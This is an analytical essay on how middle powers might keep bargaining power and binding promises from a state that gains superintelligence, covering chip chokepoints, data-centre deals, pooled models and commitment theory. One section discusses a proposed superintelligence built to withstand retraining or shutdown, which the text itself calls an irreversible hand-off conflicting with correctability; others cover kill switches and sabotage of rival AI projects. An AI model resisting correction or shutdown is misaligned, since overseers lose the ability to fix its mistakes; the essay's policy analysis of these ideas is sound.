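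Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and geopolitics, argues in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that if the leading states restrict access to their best models, a middle power will have to pick a patron. To keep its access, it must ensure that the patron would lose something by cutting it off, and it must show that it can guard secrets, as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance do. The patron also has to worry that harsh treatment will drive its partners towards the other side, which could give an ally some security.

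Both protections could expire. The second requires another side to exist, and the first ends once the patron can replace what the ally supplies. A leading state could probably build its own versions of the critical parts of the chip supply chain within several years, and superintelligence and robots would presumably shorten that time. For example, South Korean memory may be indispensable when the United States begins an intelligence explosion and unimportant a few years after it ends.

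The leading state would still have some reasons to keep allies. Foreign land and minerals would still be useful, and foreign factories might be too. Even a very strong state would find cooperative governments easier to deal with than ones that resist. Americans might also want to treat old friends well, especially if generosity required little sacrifice. This last reason may be the most important, but a country that depends on it is a vassal in the sense used here, even if its patron is kind.

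An ally therefore needs to settle the terms while its help still matters. Forethought recommends that middle powers build leverage and then use it to secure lasting protection from the superintelligence itself.

### The United Arab Emirates as a valued partner

The research institute Chatham House argues that close alignment with a leading state can be a sensible choice. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which it calls dependent but "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme of giant AI data centres. It gave up hope of full technological independence. In exchange for capital, energy and a useful location, it gained access to advanced models and a large role in the American data centre network.

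The United States would lose something by breaking its data-centre deal with the Emirates, because the American companies building there want the country's electricity and money. But the United States keeps much of the control, since the data centres need American chips and the Commerce Department decides how many may go there. The Emirati developer G42 did not get approval to buy its first large batch until November 2025, six months after the two governments announced the project.

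The Emirates' position also depends on American companies being short of capital and energy. If the American economy doubled every year, Emirati savings would soon be small by comparison, and robots could build power plants in the United States. The Emirates show that a country can depend on another without being its vassal, but not that this would still be possible after an intelligence explosion.

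Chatham House acknowledges that an aligned country has few options if its patron's priorities change, may have to adopt rules it dislikes, and loses access to the rival's technology and markets. The country should therefore get its terms in writing, including the conditions under which the patron may suspend access, and keep enough expertise to leave.

### What allied governments have said

European officials now openly doubt American protection. In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service wrote that the United States was using its economic power to impose its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. A month later President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs to get control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and dropped the threat within a week. A course at Aalborg University that assigns Aschenbrenner's essay now includes a discussion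 question on whether Denmark should align fully with the United States on AI.

The European Commission has drawn a similar conclusion about technology. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament in September 2025 that a European AI was essential to Europe's future independence. But as Chatham House points out, most EU member states still rely overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models.

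South Korea's government sounds more worried about falling behind than about its ally, the United States. In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung told the National Assembly that a day's delay in the age of AI would leave the country a generation behind, and asked it to roughly triple spending on AI. His government is paying Korean companies to develop independent models. It had also signed a technology agreement with Washington a few days before the speech, and Nvidia had promised the government and Korean companies more than 260,000 chips.

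Japan has made a similar choice. It uses American chips, cloud services and frontier models while funding Japanese-language models for its own public services. Chatham House classes this as hedging, and thinks it suits countries that have technical expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence. Hedging may be harder for Japan and South Korea, because they have nuclear-armed neighbours and rely on the United States for their defence.

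Britain has tried to gain influence by staying close to Washington. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government adopted in January 2025, proposed a new unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI so that the country would be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". In September 2025 Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States that covered joint work on AI. By December Washington had paused work on the deal over trade disputes, including disputes about food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies. Britain had no legal remedy because the deal was not legally binding.

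Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has come closest to describing the Vassal's Wager. At Davos in January 2026 he said that middle powers that negotiate alone with a hegemon perform sovereignty "while accepting subordination". He wanted Canada to work with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant data-centre companies. Canada's Privy Council Office, a government department, has also co-hosted work on more extreme possibilities. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of that work, urges governments to act immediately on global risks from advanced AI.

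Denmark, South Korea, Britain and Canada differ more in what they say about the United States than in what they do. All four still depend on American protection and chips, and all want more AI of their own. Most of their plans cover jobs, data centres and reliable supply, and would help if AI progress slowed. The plans contain much less about how to make an ally keep its promises once it has superintelligence.

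## What can allied states do to keep bargaining power?

An ally has bargaining power over the United States if Washington would lose something by cutting it off. The best source is a product that American AI companies need and cannot quickly replace, such as South Korean memory chips or Dutch chipmaking machines. Only a few allies make such a product, and it may lose its value within years. The others can host data centres, buy shares in AI companies, threaten to turn to China, build models together, or keep enough technology of their own to get through a cut-off. They have to choose before they know how fast AI will improve and how much better the best models will be than the cheap ones.

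### Four worlds for a middle power

Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment combine these two uncertainties in a matrix. One axis is the speed of progress at the frontier, and the other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage: use cheap models better than other countries do | Tiered Access: negotiate a place among the countries that get the best models |
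| Fast progress | Transform or Die: reorganise the economy before competitors do | Chokepoint World: supply something the leader cannot do without |

Allies have most to fear from the scenario called Chokepoint World. In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can copy, partly because developers have learned to block distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). American models move further ahead of Chinese ones, and American security agencies push to limit who may use them. An ally's best protection is then a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut off the ally's access.

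In a Tiered Access world, the best models are also far ahead, but governments have more time to negotiate. An ally would try to reach the top tier by proving it can guard models against spies and getting its terms in writing early.

Transform or Die suits a world where powerful AI spreads almost as fast as it improves. In that world, nobody could easily cut Germany off from AI, but German firms could still fail if foreign competitors reorganised around it first. Anton Leicht, who argued that middle powers may have to pick a patron, thinks their labour markets would have to become more flexible. If workers cannot move to the tasks that AI does badly, their firms may lose to more automated rivals and lay them off anyway.

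If progress is slow and cheap models are nearly as good as the best, a country can do well by putting AI to use. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in integrating AI into their governments and economies. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes a similar case for Britain and Canada, since a near-frontier model is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, goes further, arguing that only the United States and China are in a race where coming first matters. Other states can get all the AI they need without building frontier models, at least while open models keep catching up.

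Allied states might still depend on large suppliers even if models become cheap. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a market in which models are as interchangeable as crude oil, but only enormous companies can afford to produce them. European firms could then switch between suppliers, but those suppliers might all be American or Chinese.

Fast progress also tends to widen the gap, because a six-month delay then leaves a country further behind in capability. A country that expects an intelligence explosion should therefore plan mainly for Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy and co-authors recommend looking for chokepoints in any case, because leverage over the supply chain has some value in almost every future and the most value in the worst ones.

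### Trading chips and machines for access

The basic bargain is that allies keep supplying chips and the machines that make them, and the United States keeps selling its best AI to allies. Forethought thinks allied companies should get the same commercial terms as American ones, and allied armed forces should get comparable access.

A chip embargo would not remove any chips the leader had already installed. If the leader's computing power had been doubling every year, it would have half of what it had planned after one year of embargo, and a quarter after two. A few months without new chips would do much less, and after several years the leader could probably make its own. The threat is strongest between those two points, so it would not help allied states if an intelligence explosion were over within months.

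A South Korean embargo could take effect sooner than a Dutch one. Every new AI processor needs fast memory, so if South Korea stopped exporting it, production would slow once stocks ran out. Most of ASML's machines are in Asian chip factories, and they would keep making chips after the company stopped selling new machines. A Dutch embargo would therefore hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt the United States. The Netherlands is also less free to act than ASML's monopoly suggests, because the machines contain American parts, and US export rules, as Brookings notes, cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

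Using this kind of leverage can destroy it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, according to Cambridge's Bennett School (2026). A serious threat might push the United States to do the same, since it is already paying to bring chip production home.

Brookings therefore advises allies not to use their supply positions to apply pressure at all. It wants mutual dependence to encourage restraint on both sides. That may work while Washington keeps in mind that it depends on Japan and the Netherlands, but the June order to Anthropic came without any consultation. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht worries that governments that recognize AI's importance too late could turn to Dutch export controls in desperation. The sensible course is for allies to agree on terms early, while the possibility of an embargo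 still gives them leverage without their having to threaten one.

The leader's willingness to trade also depends on whether AI's main benefit is military or economic. If it is military, the leader can keep its models to itself and lose little, as Leicht points out. If it is economic, the leader gains by spreading AI through its own economy and preferably its allies' economies too, which gives allies a better chance of a fair bargain.

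### Hosting data centres and buying shares

American AI companies are short of electricity and building permits, and allies can offer both. In exchange, an allied government could ask that any model sold in the United States also be sold in its country. Leicht suggests that governments sign these deals with the companies rather than with the US government, because a dispute over trade or defence can easily wreck an agreement between governments. A company with billions of dollars of buildings in Norway or Canada would have its own reason to lobby against a ban on foreign users.

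A state that hosts a data centre provides land, electricity and often tax breaks, but gets little control in return. The order of June 2026 covered foreigners wherever they were, so a data centre in Frankfurt would not have kept Fable 5 available to Germans. A host government could seize the building, but the chips inside would soon be out of date and the developer could withhold its model's weights. The seizure would also frighten off other investors. Allied governments might instead demand the power to disable American data centres, a far more drastic step.

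Buying shares in AI companies has a similar weakness. Forethought suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in the leading companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access. The shares would bring in income even if AI took over much of the work at home. But a company's guarantee does not bind the American government. An ally that owned a trillion dollars of American AI shares would also lose much of that money if it cut off the supply of chips. Chatham House observes that the United Arab Emirates' investments help the United States reinforce its global dominance.

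Heavy use of American AI, too, both strengthens and weakens an ally's bargaining power. Companies would hate to lose such a customer, but the ally would also suffer more from losing their services. In June, Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers but could not.

### Threatening to turn to China

Forethought argues that an ally needs an alternative to the United States, and that China is the only other source of frontier AI. If the United States refused them access to its AI, middle powers could sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

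An ally's threat to turn to China is credible if the ally would rather do that than stay loyal after an American cut-off, even if it prefers the United States overall. Japan and South Korea would probably stay loyal. Losing the best models would hurt them, but changing sides would also lose them the American forces that protect them against China and North Korea. A country with no such enemies could leave more easily, but it usually supplies less that the United States would miss. The Netherlands is in between, since it relies on NATO against Russia.

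Washington is also trying to make it harder for states to join both American-led and rival AI initiatives. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories including Japan, South Korea and the EU that aims to secure AI supply chains. In a draft letter reported by Reuters in August 2026 and described by Brookings, the State Department tells recipients that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target seems to be China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 members. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a project shared by Germany and Japan. It is not publicly known whether the department will send the letter.

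Allies can use Chinese open-weight models without changing alliances. A hospital in Lyon that has downloaded one can fall back on it if an American company cuts off its service. Chatham House considers dependence on foreign open models much better than dependence on foreign proprietary ones, though it is still dependence, because the next version may not be open. A threat to switch to Chinese models is smaller than a threat to sell ASML machines to China, but Washington could find it credible.

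### Building a frontier model together

Allied states can fully protect their bargaining power only by having a frontier model of their own. Leicht estimates that one would cost about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion. Ideally, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan would share the project. But Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer to protect their separate deals with Washington, so Leicht would start with Canada and as many European countries as would join.

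The full group could afford the project, which would cost $125 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of its combined output. The difficulty is persuading finance ministries to borrow for something with no obvious customers. Leicht proposes treating the model like a warplane, which a country buys because it needs one. The project would be run like a private AI company, with highly paid engineers and very little interference from its sponsors.

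Allied states would need their supply-chain leverage to build a pooled AI model, so the model would not replace that leverage. The project would need around three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which the United States could refuse to export, and coding agents, the best of which are American. Washington could also add tariffs or stop sharing intelligence, which would be especially serious for Europe while it supports Ukraine. To get the project started, allies would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips.

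Even $500 billion might not be enough for the allies to catch up. The largest American technology companies are due to spend more than that on computing clusters in 2026 alone. Not all of that goes into training models, and a newcomer can copy published ideas, but the companies' own AI speeds up their research. The allies would also have to keep paying after the fourth year. Leicht thinks the project probably will not happen, and Forethought does not recommend that middle powers try to build frontier AI.

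National projects are much smaller. Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips for models that control robots and other machines. That is less than 1 percent of the number in Leicht's estimate, although the chips are newer and more powerful. Noetra may be very useful to Japanese factories, but it would not give Japan a substitute for the best American model.

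### Keeping alternatives at selected layers

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", which means keeping alternatives at some layers of AI technology and accepting dependence at others. The layers include models, data, cloud services and the systems that run factories and public services. For example, a German hospital might use an American model but regularly test a replacement and store its data in a form that another model could read. If the hospital lost access to the American model, it would stay open by switching to the replacement, though it would get worse answers for a while.

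Allies would share expensive work such as large training runs, and each would decide how to use the results. Brookings recommends that they concentrate on power grids, railways, hospitals and defence, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. They could not hope to compete on price with China, which installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

Governments could pay for much of this through purchases they already make. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If they promised a fixed share of certain contracts to suppliers from participating countries, those suppliers could borrow against the future income. Airbus grew this way, with binding orders and one company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had committees and standards, but no single party was responsible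 for delivering a product, and it never produced a rival to the American companies.

The whole programme would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than Europe has promised. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large AI computing centres, none of which is likely to open before mid-2028. The programme also leaves allies dependent on American chips. Brookings suggests stockpiling them, which would keep hospitals and power grids running but would not help an ally keep up during an intelligence explosion. Modular sovereignty is a good defence against a ban like the 18-day one in June 2026, but it would offer very little protection against a leader with superintelligence.

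### Leicht and Caffarra on Europe's factories

Leicht and the economist Cristina Caffarra disagree about whether Europe's industry could give it leverage over American AI. Leicht thinks it could, because AI cannot do everything alone. A model might design a new medicine, but somebody still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at this work. If they combined their factories and data with American models, both sides would profit and neither could easily leave the arrangement. Leicht also wants governments to screen foreign takeovers, so that American investors cannot buy the factories before their owners realise what they are worth.

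Caffarra (2026) replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that the division of profits depends on what each side could do without the other. Once a factory has reorganised itself around one American model, running on an American company's computers, it cannot credibly threaten to leave. The model would also have been exposed to the factory's processes, prices and trade secrets. A second essay, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), adds that a contract would not help for long, because circumstances change and long-term provisions are almost never enforceable. European businesses once expected fair treatment from American search engines and app stores, which also needed them, but the platforms set the terms. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and make more use of open-weight models.

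Part of the disagreement is about facts:

- Leicht expects open models, now about four months behind the frontier, to fall further behind as American companies hide their best systems and use them to build better ones. Caffarra says open models have significantly narrowed the gap and that European companies are already adopting them.
- Leicht thinks small, specialised models do badly on both cost and quality, according to Caffarra, who replies that this belief rests on the frontier companies' own announcements.
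- Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that AI only looks like earlier digital products. For Caffarra, the history of those products is the best guide to what will happen.

Caffarra and Leicht each make an assumption that weakens their own argument. If Caffarra is right that open models are almost as good as the best ones, a factory can switch to one, and an American company cannot demand much for its model. Caffarra's trap then depends on factories being unable to move their data and software, a problem that better technical standards could partly prevent. If Leicht is right that the best models will be far ahead, factories will need them badly, and the American companies will be in a strong position to claim most of the profit.

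Caffarra has the better argument about what happens after a factory commits to one supplier. Leicht's answer would be stronger if allies insisted on being able to change models, as Brookings recommends. But Caffarra's essays do not solve the problem that, if the gap is large and growing, a European system built on open models would be independent but far behind. Leicht seems to accept that hosting foreign data centres, a popular offer, is a weak one, since Caffarra quotes him as conceding that it is "not a geopolitical strategy".

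### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea has almost everything these strategies require. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory AI chips need, and the country has its own shipyards, car makers and telecommunications companies. In 2025 it produced more notable AI models than any country except the United States and China. In Chokepoint World it could trade memory for access, and if cheap models were nearly as good as the best, it could use them in its many factories.

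Brazil has no comparable role in the chip supply chain, so it would have little to trade in Chokepoint World. It can offer clean electricity, minerals, and a market of more than 200 million people. Chatham House regards cheap, reliable energy as an advantage for countries that want to run AI, but several countries can supply it, so an American company could build its next data centre elsewhere. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that countries like Brazil could become sources of data and testing grounds for other countries' AI.

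Brazil would do best if cheap models stayed nearly as capable as the most advanced ones. It could then adapt open models to Portuguese and to its own hospitals and farms. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) draws on a Brazilian research project that divides AI into eight layers, from data and energy to cybersecurity and safety rules. Belli considers self-sufficiency impossible for most countries and wants them to learn to understand, adapt and regulate systems they did not make.

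An ally's bargaining power depends on what it needs from the United States as well as on what it supplies. South Korea's exports matter much more to AI than Brazil's do, yet South Korea is not always freer to resist American pressure. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on both countries. South Korea, which depends on American troops and had more exports at stake, promised $350 billion of investment in the United States to get its rate down to 15 percent. Brazil faced tariffs of 50 percent on many goods, partly because it was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. It convicted him anyway, and in November President Trump exempted Brazilian coffee and beef after Americans complained about food prices.

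### The effect on safety

An allied frontier project would add another developer to the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the winner less safe. At an enmity of 0.4, an allied project that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce the winner's safety from 50 to 25 percent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the United States would mind a Canadian or European victory much less than a Chinese one. But the allies would start late, with their taxpayers' money and against American resistance, and they would be tempted to save time on safety tests.

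More developers need not mean more racing if an agreement already limits how fast they can go. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. This works only if the slowdown is already in place. An allied project launched now, without one, would be much more like the extra team in Armstrong's model.

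Selling chipmaking machines to China would also be dangerous, because a smaller American lead would leave less time for safety work. Even a threat to sell could push the United States to hurry.

Allied states could use their chokepoints more constructively by making sales conditional on outside safety tests. South Korea could do this with memory, and the Netherlands with chipmaking machines. Forethought expects that middle powers would demand a pause if they were on course to be dominated. It says one benefit of strengthening them is that they could press both leading states to pause. It also warns that strengthening them could raise the risk of war, intensify competition, and lead governments alarmed about superintelligence to speed up its arrival.

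Allies might not use their leverage to ask for caution. So far, their governments have mostly asked for more chips, more data centres and secure access to the best models. A government that threatens to withhold memory chips unless it gets the newest model can hardly also threaten to withhold them unless the developer delays that model. If allies put access first, they may use their bargaining power to get a share in the race sooner. They are more likely to ask for caution if they already feel safe from being cut off, or if they come to believe that no winner could control the AGI it had built.

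## Can a dominant state make a promise of restraint that holds?

A state can make a believable promise of restraint while it still needs other countries. Once it is dominant, the promise holds only if the state wants to keep it or has made itself unable to break it. A state that gains power may no longer benefit from keeping its earlier promises, which political scientists call the commitment problem. Several measures could ease this problem, but most of them stop working at about the time weaker states would need them.

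### Why a sincere promise can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would spare both of them the losses of war. One of his answers is that nobody can force a state to keep its side of a deal, which can prevent an agreement even if each government knows exactly what the other wants. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. People who expect to meet again often cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. This doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who is cheated would be dead, and it would not help a permanently subordinate state, because that state could not punish the dominant one.

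Rising powers face the same difficulty. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack. Fearon argues that the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because Austria would have had to give way once Russia was stronger. In his account, a declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an invasion. Germany today might fear an American superintelligence for a similar reason. It does not expect the United States to invade, but it might have to accept terms it can now refuse.

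Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before a deal becomes impossible. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of what the two states are fighting over, and the rising state's chance of winning one is about to increase by Δ. If both states care about the long run, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If two rivals are equal and one is about to become certain of victory, Δ is 0.5. The other will fight before that happens if a war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake, and will accept the coming peace if a war would destroy more. The dominant state could then take everything by force, but the fighting would destroy a share d, so it leaves its rival d and takes the rest.

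On this model, the more ruinous a loser can make a war, the more it keeps. If superintelligence let its owner disarm other countries without bloodshed, as MacAskill and Hadshar think possible, d would be close to zero and those countries would keep almost nothing.

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Powell's condition suggests that the risk is lower between the United States and China as long as each can still destroy the other's cities, because d, the share of value that war destroys, would be very high.

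### A deal that both rivals would want

The United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that both might want this, because a state with a 20 percent chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything.

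Suppose that each government values an outcome at the square root of its share, so each extra percentage point is worth less than the one before.

| | Value of racing | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| China, with a 20% chance of winning | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| United States, with an 80% chance | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

Both countries gain from the deal, and any deal that gave China between 4 and 36 percent would be better for both than racing. The square root is a modest assumption, since MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US government guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that assume people dislike risk considerably more. But a government that valued every percentage point equally would gain nothing from the deal.

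The deal insures both states against losing the race, but the winner no longer needs that insurance and gains by breaking its promise. If the United States wins, its payoff is 0.89 from keeping the promise and 1 from breaking it. If China wins, it has to hand over 80 percent of everything, so its payoff is 0.45 from keeping the promise and 1 from breaking it. The state that was less likely to win therefore has the greater temptation to cheat if it does win.

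A promise can be worth accepting even if it might be broken. Suppose China had to drop out of the race in return for its 20 percent. It should agree if it thinks the United States is more than 45 percent likely to keep its word, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. If the United States offered only 5 percent, China would need to be 89 percent sure. A promise that was believed would also make both countries more willing to pause, as the race model suggested.

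Small promises are easier to keep. Giving away 1 percent would lower the victorious United States' utility from 1 to 0.995, and even a mild sense of obligation might outweigh that loss. China would reject 1 percent, which would give it a utility of only 0.10, but Germany has no chance of winning and would be better off with 1 percent than with nothing. An ally can therefore accept a promise that the winner has little reason to break. A country can live well on 1 percent of an enormous economy, but the same reasoning applies less well to independence, because a country cannot do much with 1 percent of its sovereignty.

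### Ikenberry's case for strategic restraint

Some leading states have restrained themselves when they could have tried to dominate. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) studies the settlements that followed major wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of such a war gains a "windfall" of power and can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order that they accept willingly.

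To win other states' consent, a dominant state joins institutions that limit every member, including itself. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. It gave up some freedom of action, and in return other countries accepted an order that suited it and has outlasted the Cold War.

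Ikenberry compares such restraint to life under a constitution, where a party that loses an election accepts the result because its losses are limited and temporary. He argues that a wider gap in power makes a bargain over restraint more likely, since the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and weaker states have more reason to want protection. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states. One of his examples is the Soviet Union's acceptance of a united Germany inside NATO. He argues that Soviet leaders expected Western institutions to make the West less likely to take advantage of them.

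Ikenberry's argument that a wider power gap helps is plausible for a lead like America's in 1945, but it probably fails for a lead as large as superintelligence might bring. In 1945 the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union, and winning their consent was far easier than ruling them by force. It could also expect its lead to shrink as Europe and Japan recovered, so it made sense to trade some power at its peak for rules that would last. A state with superintelligence might need no allies, find coercion easy and expect to stay ahead permanently, in which case it would gain very little from other states' consent.

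Some scholars doubt that institutions restrain a leading state even in ordinary times. Schweller (2001) praised Ikenberry's book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* but doubted that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit American power.

Ikenberry has become more worried too. In February 2026 he told a student interviewer that the Trump administration was actively trying to undermine the order the United States had built (Maben 2026, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*). He still thought the order's institutions were very hard to destroy. For example, the United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, although a president can hollow out the alliance. But he expected mistrust to continue after Trump leaves office, because other countries now know that Americans can elect such a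 president twice. As a remedy, he proposed that Congress take back powers over trade and security that presidents exercise through executive orders.

An American promise about AI would be stronger if Congress made it law. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, whereas repealing a law takes a majority in both houses. A law would give allies some protection against one hostile president, but much less against a lasting change in what American voters want.

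### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine's experience tests written promises by much stronger states. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its independence and borders and not to use force against it. South Seattle Emerald's *Weekend Reads* (2025) quotes a further promise not to use economic coercion "designed to subordinate to their own interest" Ukraine's exercise of its sovereign rights. This comes close to a promise not to make Ukraine a vassal.

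Ukraine wanted security guarantees, but these would have amounted to an alliance, which the United States, Britain and Russia were all unwilling to form (Euromaidan Press, 2014). Ukraine instead received weaker "assurances" that the three countries would call on the United Nations and consult each other if it were attacked (Encyclopedia of Ukraine, *Budapest Memorandum*). Russia could veto any Security Council action against itself.

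Russia and the United States reaffirmed the Budapest Memorandum's assurances to Ukraine in 2009 (Polskie Radio, 2025). Five years later Russia annexed Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. The United States, Britain and France sent money and weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, but ruled out intervening directly because they did not want to fight Russia (doc.surf, *Budapest Memorandum*). The Western countries broadly kept their 1994 promises, which did not include defending Ukraine.

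The Budapest Memorandum's failure does not prove that all such assurances are worthless. Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar ones, and Russia has not invaded either country. The weapons Ukraine gave up were also not a working deterrent, because Moscow still controlled the launch codes.

The most useful lesson for AI comes from the timing of the exchange. Ukraine had handed over all its warheads by mid-1996, while the promises it received were supposed to last indefinitely. Another part of the bargain went better. Under a January 1994 agreement, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations as Ukraine sent it warheads, so either side could stop if the other did. South Korea would repeat Ukraine's mistake if it gave up control over its memory chips in return for a promise of permanent access to American AI. It would be safer to keep delivering chips in stages and receive something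 usable at each stage, such as the newest model and the computers to run it.

### Superintelligence that refuses to attack

A promise would be much more believable if the leading state could not break it. Forethought proposes that middle powers demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States would give up only the ability to seize control of other countries, which Forethought thinks is not an important American goal. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and would not attack American data centres or threaten nuclear war.

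A later American government could still get around the AI's refusal by retraining the AI, switching it off or training a more powerful one without the rule. Congress could change the law, and the armed forces could destroy the data centres the AI ran on. The promise would be binding only if the AI could withstand all of these, so Americans would have to give it power permanently. Forethought calls this an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI" and suspects that most Americans would reject it.

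Such an AI would also conflict with a basic aim of safety research, which is to let people correct or shut down an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Because nobody could correct this one, both Germans and Americans would have to live with any mistake its designers had made for as long as the AI protected them.

A rule requiring restraint is hard to write. Invading Denmark would obviously break it. Cutting off Denmark's access to AI or buying its largest companies could also end its independence, but governments and investors do similar things legally now. A rule that banned only invasion would permit vassalage, and one broad enough to prevent vassalage might also forbid ordinary trade disputes.

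Other countries would find it very hard to check that the refusal was binding. Inspectors who watched the AI's training might learn what rules it followed, but they would also have to establish that no group of people and other AIs could overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting "who would win this civil war". Forethought expects people to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which they could not take it back. Foreign governments might then not know for years whether the promise had become binding, and Americans might not notice when they lost the power to change it.

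AI might eventually make some promises easier to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to produce new ways to make credible commitments and to monitor agreements without exposing secrets. But the leading state would probably get this technology first, at about the time it stopped needing a deal.

A less ambitious promise could still be useful while the leading state depends on others. Suppose the models used by the American armed forces refused to help attack an ally. A president could order engineers to remove the refusal, but this would take time and involve people who might object, resign or warn the public. The delay and any warning would give allies a chance to respond before an attack.

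### Threats against the leader's data centres

Allies could instead try to secure a way to punish a broken promise. Forethought suggests that countries that trade chips for access to AI could demand "kill switches" on American data centres. They could then disable the data centres if the United States reached superintelligence and cut off their access. The United States would have to agree to this while it still needed their chips.

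A kill switch would work like a hostage, with some of the same dangers. As the United States grew stronger, it would want to remove the switches or move its AI somewhere safe. Its allies would know this and might be tempted to use the switches while they still worked. Shutting down the data centres would also hurt the allies, because their own hospitals and companies would probably be using them, and the United States might treat the shutdown as an act of war.

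Accidents would be a further risk. Suppose five allies each had a switch, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of using it by mistake or for a bad reason. The chance of at least one such shutdown in ten years would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

Requiring three of the five to agree would make a mistake much less likely. It would also weaken the threat, since the United States would need to win over only three allies to keep its data centres running.

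Rivals might be able to threaten each other without anyone's permission. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the project behind it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If this deterrence works, neither the United States nor China gets far enough ahead that others need a promise of restraint from it.

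The arrangement is less stable than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. A nuclear threat deters a launch, which everyone would notice, but a threat of sabotage has to deter a gradual increase in capability, and neither side may know how much the other will tolerate. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments could disagree about who is ahead. A secret cyberattack could also badly weaken one side without its knowledge. Both sides might then enter a confrontation expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a state that is falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision.

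Sabotage could also reward whoever acts first. In Powell's model, let f be the increase in a state's chance of winning if it attacks first, and the decrease if its rival does. With patient states, no peaceful division of what is at stake can last when

2f(1 − d) > d.

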